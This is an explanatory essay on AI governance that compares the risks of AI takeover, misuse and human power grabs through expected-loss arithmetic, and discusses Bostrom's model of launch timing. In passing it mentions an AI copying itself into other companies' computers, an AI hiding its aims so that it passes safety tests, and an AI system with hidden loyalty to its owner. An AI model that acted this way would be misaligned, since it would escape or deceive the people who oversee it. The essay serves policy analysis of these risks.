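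On 3 December officials met the companies to agree on dates. Each company is to hire its auditor by the end of the month, and the board committees should meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So most of the accord was still a plan when they met.

All four promises concern what companies do. Trump signed them, but none limits how he or the army may use AI. The administration's task force does not check his power either. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The president can dismiss Clayton and Bessent at any time.

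A company can drop a promise more easily than it can ignore a law. Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers. But American states can't regulate the federal government, so no Illinois law could limit a president's use of AI. California is using the courts, where a judge could order changes that an invited evaluator can only recommend. It sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

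The European Union has the strongest powers over companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, make a company restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act also restrains governments in some ways, such as by banning some kinds of social scoring and limiting police use of live facial recognition in public. But it exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which probably includes the systems most useful in a coup.

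| Measure | Whom it mainly restrains | What backs it up | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | the company | publicity | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | the AI | publicity | OpenAI |
| White House accord | the companies | reputation | each company, for itself |
| Illinois's audit law | the companies | state law | Illinois's legislature, or Congress |
| EU AI Act | the companies and some public bodies | fines and withdrawal | EU lawmakers |

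These measures affect ordinary users only indirectly, when a company tightens its filters or terms of service. None of the measures stops a head of government from putting an army of robots under his personal command. To prevent that, citizens still depend on elections, courts and a legislature that controls the budget. Courts sometimes restrain the government, as when Judge Lin struck down the government-wide ban on Anthropic. But courts rely on officials to obey their rulings, and AI could replace many of those officials.

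### Would checks be too slow in an emergency?

Someone who fears an AI takeover may object that these checks take time. If an AI system were copying itself into other companies' computers, a president who had to wait for a committee might lose the chance to stop it, since AI systems could act much faster than any committee.

Simple arithmetic supports part of the objection. Suppose an action needs the agreement of $k$ people, each of whom independently approves a bad action with probability $p$ and blocks a good one with probability $q$. A bad action then goes ahead with probability $p^k$, and a good one fails with probability

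$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

Suppose one decision-maker wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad actions and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good ones. If three such people must all approve, and their errors are independent, about one in 8,000 bad actions gets through, but 14 per cent of good ones are rejected. Requiring several approvals therefore makes sense where wrongly approving an action would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, such as sending robots into a city or removing a model's restrictions. Where delay could be fatal, one person should be able to act.

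This suggests that one official could shut down a data centre, while restarting it or extending the shutdown would require the agreement of others. A shutdown can do harm, since a hospital may depend on the computers, and a plotter could declare an AI emergency to switch off his rivals' systems. A limit of a few days would reduce that danger, provided somebody else decided on any extension. The officials also have to be independent. Three officials who fear the same president, or who ask the same AI model for advice, may make the same mistake.

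Unchecked controllers can also be slow to act, because they hide their errors. In 1983, engineers starting up a Soviet reactor in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Nobody fixed the flaw in the other reactors of that type, and it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. The authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, and told the world about the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Inspectors with the right to publish might have forced a repair in the three years before the accident, when there was no emergency and a delay would have done little harm.

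Evaluators inside AI companies could do the same, and they would not slow an emergency response, since nobody needs their permission to act. But they may struggle to keep up with the AI. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

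## How can the risks be weighed against each other?

One way to weigh an AI takeover, dispersed misuse and a power grab against each other is to compare the expected loss (probability times harm) under different policies. The totals are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them. But the same arithmetic can show how bad a tyranny, or how ineffective a safety measure, would have to be for a different policy to have the lowest expected loss. People may be able to agree on these thresholds even if they disagree about the exact probabilities.

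### When a safety measure creates a danger

Airbags save adults in car crashes but have killed some children, so a regulator who requires them has to count both effects. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener collected similar cases, such as pollution controls that clean the air but leave hazardous solid waste. They call the danger a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger it creates or increases a "countervailing risk". In risk-risk analysis, analysts weigh the two together and examine who bears the new risk, because a measure may protect some people by endangering others.

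*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) applies the method to a possible catastrophe. Nuclear explosives could push away an asteroid heading for Earth, but a country that kept them ready could also use them in a war. Baum could not say whether such a programme would make the world safer overall, because its effect on the risk of war is unclear. The AI case is harder, because its risks cannot be estimated as well as astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth.

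Some environmentalists distrust this kind of analysis. Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* describes how the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly because leaders of environmental groups, who thought risk analysis held up regulation, wanted her to. Similarly, an AI company that dislikes a rule can always name some danger the rule might create, so analysts should check how large that danger is rather than leave it out.

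A few measures, such as slowing AI development, might reduce several dangers at once. Forethought suggests that governments might slow development for fear of coups even if fear of an AI takeover doesn't persuade them to. Comparing the sizes of the risks matters more for measures that reduce one danger by increasing another, such as putting the strongest AI under a single authority.

### An invented example

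Let $p$ be the probability of an outcome and $h$ the harm it would do. With $T$ for an AI takeover, $M$ for dispersed misuse and $G$ for a power grab, the expected loss under a policy is

$$L = p_T h_T + p_M h_M + p_G h_G + D.$$

$D$ is the number of deaths due to delay, which AI would have prevented if people had got it sooner. The formula assumes that at most one of the three catastrophes happens, because otherwise it would count some deaths twice.

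Suppose a government is considering tighter centralised control of the strongest AI, and that the tighter control would cause no delay. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Deaths if it happens | Probability without tighter control | Probability with it | Expected deaths without it | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 4 billion | 10% | 5% | 400 million | 200 million |
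| Dispersed misuse | 500 million | 4% | 1% | 20 million | 5 million |
| Power grab | 100 million | 3% | 10% | 3 million | 10 million |
| Total | | | | 423 million | 215 million |

Tighter control roughly halves the expected deaths, even though it more than triples the chance of a power grab.

Someone who fears tyranny more than the table does can calculate how bad it would have to be to reverse the result. Tighter control saves 200 million expected deaths from takeovers and 15 million from misuse, and it makes a power grab 7 percentage points more likely. The two effects cancel out when

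$$h_G = \frac{200\text{ million} + 15\text{ million}}{0.07} \approx 3.1\text{ billion}.$$

So a power grab would have to be as bad as about 3.1 billion deaths, almost twelve times Rummel's highest total for murders by governments in the twentieth century.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the control works. If control cuts the chance of a takeover by only half a percentage point, from 10 to 9.5 per cent, it prevents 20 million expected deaths from takeovers instead of 200 million, and the threshold falls to 500 million, or about one person in sixteen. The Khmer Rouge killed a far larger share of Cambodians, so a world government could reach the threshold without being nearly as murderous as the worst national governments.

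### What moves the answer

The figure of 4 billion deaths assumes that a takeover kills half of humanity. Ryan Greenblatt gives the same share as a rough guess at the average toll in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, though he calls the guess very speculative. He thinks people should act much the same whether they expect 25 per cent of humanity to die or 90 per cent. That seems right for deciding whether to prevent takeovers at all, since both tolls would be appalling. The difference matters more when comparing takeover with tyranny, because the threshold in the example is about 1.6 billion deaths if a takeover kills 25 per cent of humanity and 5.4 billion if it kills 90 per cent.

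A tyranny might do most of its harm by making life worse for the people it doesn't kill. Health economists compare illness with death by giving each year of life a weight, from 1 for a year in full health down to 0 for a year no better than being dead. The same method can express the harm to survivors as a number of deaths, if people accept that the two are comparable. Suppose that people who die lose an average of 40 years of life. A power grab that killed 100 million people would then be as bad as 3.1 billion deaths if it also took the equivalent of about 15 good years from everyone on Earth. A regime that made life half as good would do this in 30 years, and one that made life a tenth worse would take about 150.

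The lower threshold, 500 million deaths, would be reached if each person lost the equivalent of two good years of life. A regime that made life a tenth worse would do that in 20 years, and one ruler can stay in power that long. The case against weak controls therefore doesn't depend on lock-in, while the case against effective ones largely does. A permanent tyranny would eventually pass either threshold, however mild its oppression, if the suffering of people not yet born counts.

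The weights are open to dispute. Many people in harsh dictatorships fall in love and bring up children, and would object to having their lives counted as half lost. Others endure torture so bad that they would rather die, which a scale can't represent if its lowest value is zero, for death. Allowing negative weights solves that problem but makes the result depend even more on how many people a regime would torture, which nobody can predict.

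Extinction would prevent all future lives, but a permanent tyranny would also affect everyone who came later, so counting future generations doesn't settle the matter in favour of preventing takeovers. Suppose that a quarter of AI takeovers lead to extinction, which is again Greenblatt's guess, and that half of all power grabs become permanent. In the example, tighter control then lowers the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 3.5 points. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should accept this trade-off only if a permanent tyranny would destroy less than about 36 per cent of the future's value. That threshold doesn't depend on the number of future people, because both disasters affect all of them. Counting takeovers that leave people alive but permanently powerless would strengthen the case for control.

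Tighter control may also concentrate power without making AI any safer, for example if a country creates a single national project and foreign rivals build the same systems a few months later. If tighter control did nothing to prevent takeovers or misuse but still made power grabs more likely, expected deaths would rise from 423 million to 430 million. If it were equally likely to succeed completely or fail completely, the threshold would be about 1.5 billion. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans to prevent extreme concentration of power could also backfire, and for now advises most people to keep the risk of such concentration in mind rather than work on it directly.

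### Why published probabilities cannot simply be added

Christiano's 50 per cent estimate can't meaningfully be added to the 23 per cent estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people. Christiano was talking about companies building AI as fast as they can, with alignment methods he considers unproven, while the 23 per cent estimate is for a scenario in which researchers have solved alignment.

To combine such figures, a forecaster first has to estimate how likely each world is. As an invented example, suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive and that researchers have a 60 per cent chance of solving alignment first. If they succeed, there is a 23 per cent chance of rule by a few people. If they fail, there is a 50 per cent chance of an AI takeover and, for simplicity, no chance of lasting rule by a few. The overall chances are then

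$$0.6 \times 23\% \approx 14\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 50\% = 20\%,$$

which add up to about 34 per cent.

The same calculation quantifies the trade-off between solving alignment and preventing power grabs. If more research raises the chance of solving alignment from 60 to 80 per cent, the chance of an AI takeover falls by 10 percentage points, to 10 per cent, and the chance of rule by a few people rises by 4.6 points, to about 18 per cent. The research is worth doing unless rule by a few people would be more than about twice as bad as an AI takeover. Davidson thinks a human takeover might be worse, but his argument seems too uncertain to show that it would be twice as bad.

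Forecasters also estimate different events. *AGI catastrophe and takeover* (2023) uses comparisons with past events to estimate a 5 to 60 per cent chance that AI will gain control of the resources people control now. People could lose those resources and survive, so this range doesn't contradict much lower estimates of the risk of extinction. The period also matters, since a 5 per cent risk over a century is very different from a 5 per cent risk next year.

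Forecasters usually take into account how they expect people to respond to a risk. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction below 1 per cent may be assuming that governments will take precautions. If so, the low figure doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary, because it depends partly on them. To judge a policy, a policymaker needs two forecasts from the same person, one with the policy and one without it, but these are rarely published together.

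The dangers also affect one another, since a usurper might lose power to his own AI. In an online discussion of Forethought's work on coups, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that a usurper can't easily use people to check the AI, because most people oppose his plan. If one in five of the additional power grabs in the table became AI takeovers, this would add about 55 million expected deaths under tighter control and cancel about a quarter of the advantage of tighter control.

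A successful power grab could have the opposite effect. Finnveden thinks the remaining risk of an AI takeover would then be much lower, partly because the race within that country would be over. There would also be some evidence that the AI is aligned, because it could have taken power itself but gave it to the person it was working for.

### What does waiting cost?

About 60 million people die every year, most of them from age-related and other illnesses. If superintelligence could cure those illnesses, each year of delay would lead to preventable deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

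His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97 per cent.

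That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out who controls the treatments. A tyrant could keep them for his friends, but even if there were only an even chance that the treatments reached everyone, the highest acceptable risk would still be about 94 per cent. The 1,400-year figure is so large that most other objections, including good ones, barely change the result.

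The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability $p$, a year of safety work removes a share $g$ of that risk, and a share $m$ of people die during the year anyway. Waiting a year raises the chance of success by $pg$. But those who die during the year miss the benefits, which they would have had with probability $1-p$. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile, roughly, as long as

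$$pg > (1-p)m.$$

If $m$ is 2.5 per cent, which matches an average of 40 more years of life, and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom's full formula gives a delay of about nine years. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the delay shortens to about four years because the work is finished sooner. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

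This model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom spreads the risk of death evenly over people's lives, although it falls mostly on the old. This gives a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. At the real rate of about 0.75 per cent, people should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 7 per cent instead of 20, at least if the wait is short.

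Bostrom notes that the old and the ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. In the same simple model, a ruler with ten years left to live, acting for his own sake, would launch once the risk fell to 50 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more. Centralised control could therefore hasten a dangerous launch if the person in control was old and selfish.

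In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually to move quickly until developers have the system, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. Researchers could learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors, so a pause at that point would improve safety the most. He also models a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing tests and waiting if it fails. He assumes that a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30 per cent of the time. If such a system hid its aims, it would pass more than 70 per cent of the time, and developers following the policy would launch it too soon.

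The harm from delay can be compared with the other dangers by counting deaths. In the invented example, tighter control prevents 208 million expected deaths. If it also delays AI that would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, a delay of about three and a half years would cancel that benefit. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the delay would have to last about 35 years to do so.

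Bostrom worries about the power a government would need to enforce a delay. He also worries that exemptions for national security would move AI work from companies to the military and could increase the risk of a coup.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for other work. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65, so not everyone past middle age wants an early launch. A reader of the LessWrong copy feared that people would quote the paper's calculation as a general argument for speed, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of valuing lives as the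 whole truth, and was examining one part of a complicated question at a time.

### Choices that people can undo

If nobody knows which policy is best, there is a good case for choosing one that people can reverse later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about wild land in 1974. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't easily turn a reservoir back into a wild valley. A simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of keeping the choice open.

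Suppose a new control on AI has a 50% chance of saving 200 million lives and a 50% chance of leading to a tyranny that kills 300 million people. If the control is permanent, it would on average cause 50 million more deaths than it prevents, so people should reject it. But if they could end it early enough to prevent four fifths of the tyranny's killings, it would save a net 70 million lives on average and be worth trying.

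This argument counts against some forms of openness. A company that keeps a model's weights secret can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. The argument counts equally against some forms of control. If a government gives one leader command of an army of robots, nobody may be able to take that command away from him.

An expiry date doesn't make a power reversible if its holder also controls the renewal, as happened in Germany in 1937. Bostrom describes a more innocent way a pause on AI could become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait, and by the time they are old, others with the same preference will have replaced them. He finds a voluntary pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. But that may happen before the system is safe, especially if the lead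 is only a few months.

Reversibility also depends on noticing a mistake in time. People would probably notice a massacre, but an AI system's hidden loyalty to its owner might go undetected until the owner used it. Sometimes every option, including waiting, has permanent effects. If a government has good evidence that a rival is about to launch a dangerous system, it might lose its chance to prevent the launch while it waits for more information.

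### Objections to expected value

The total of 215 million deaths is calculated from guesses, and changing one of them can move it by 100 million. Bostrom introduces the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Writing the guesses down is still useful because it lets other people find the one they disagree with. A minister who rejects tighter control because "the risk of tyranny is too great" has also compared two probabilities and two harms, but without saying what they were.

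Thresholds make the method less dependent on exact guesses, but it still fails when the uncertainty is too large. If someone doesn't know whether control would cut the risk of a takeover by half a percentage point or five, the threshold for tyranny could be anywhere between 500 million and 3.1 billion deaths. In that case, finding out whether the control works would help more than arguing about how bad tyranny is.

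Very small probabilities create a different problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Broughel urges policymakers to avoid this trap in *Rules for Robots*, a paper on AI governance.

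Arguments about AI risk become unreliable when they multiply tiny probabilities by the number of people who might ever live. If that number were ten million billion, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million expected lives, and a government could use this to justify almost any crackdown. But the crackdown might equally have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a permanent tyranny over the same people. Nobody can tell which of two such tiny probabilities is larger, so the calculation can't show whether the crackdown is justified. This problem is much less serious for a 5 per cent chance of a disaster within the lifetimes of people already alive, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than that.

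Some people would rather avoid the worst possible outcome than get the best average. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and when he adds this caution to his model, the recommended delays generally grow. But avoiding the worst outcome isn't much help as a rule for choosing between human control and its absence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strict versions of the precautionary principle because every option carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all. People also disagree about whether human extinction or a permanent regime of torture would be the worst outcome.

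Expected-value calculations also leave out consent. A patient with heart disease can decide for himself whether to have the operation, but a company or government that launches superintelligence would decide for eight billion people. Many of them might refuse the gamble even if they accepted every number in the calculation.
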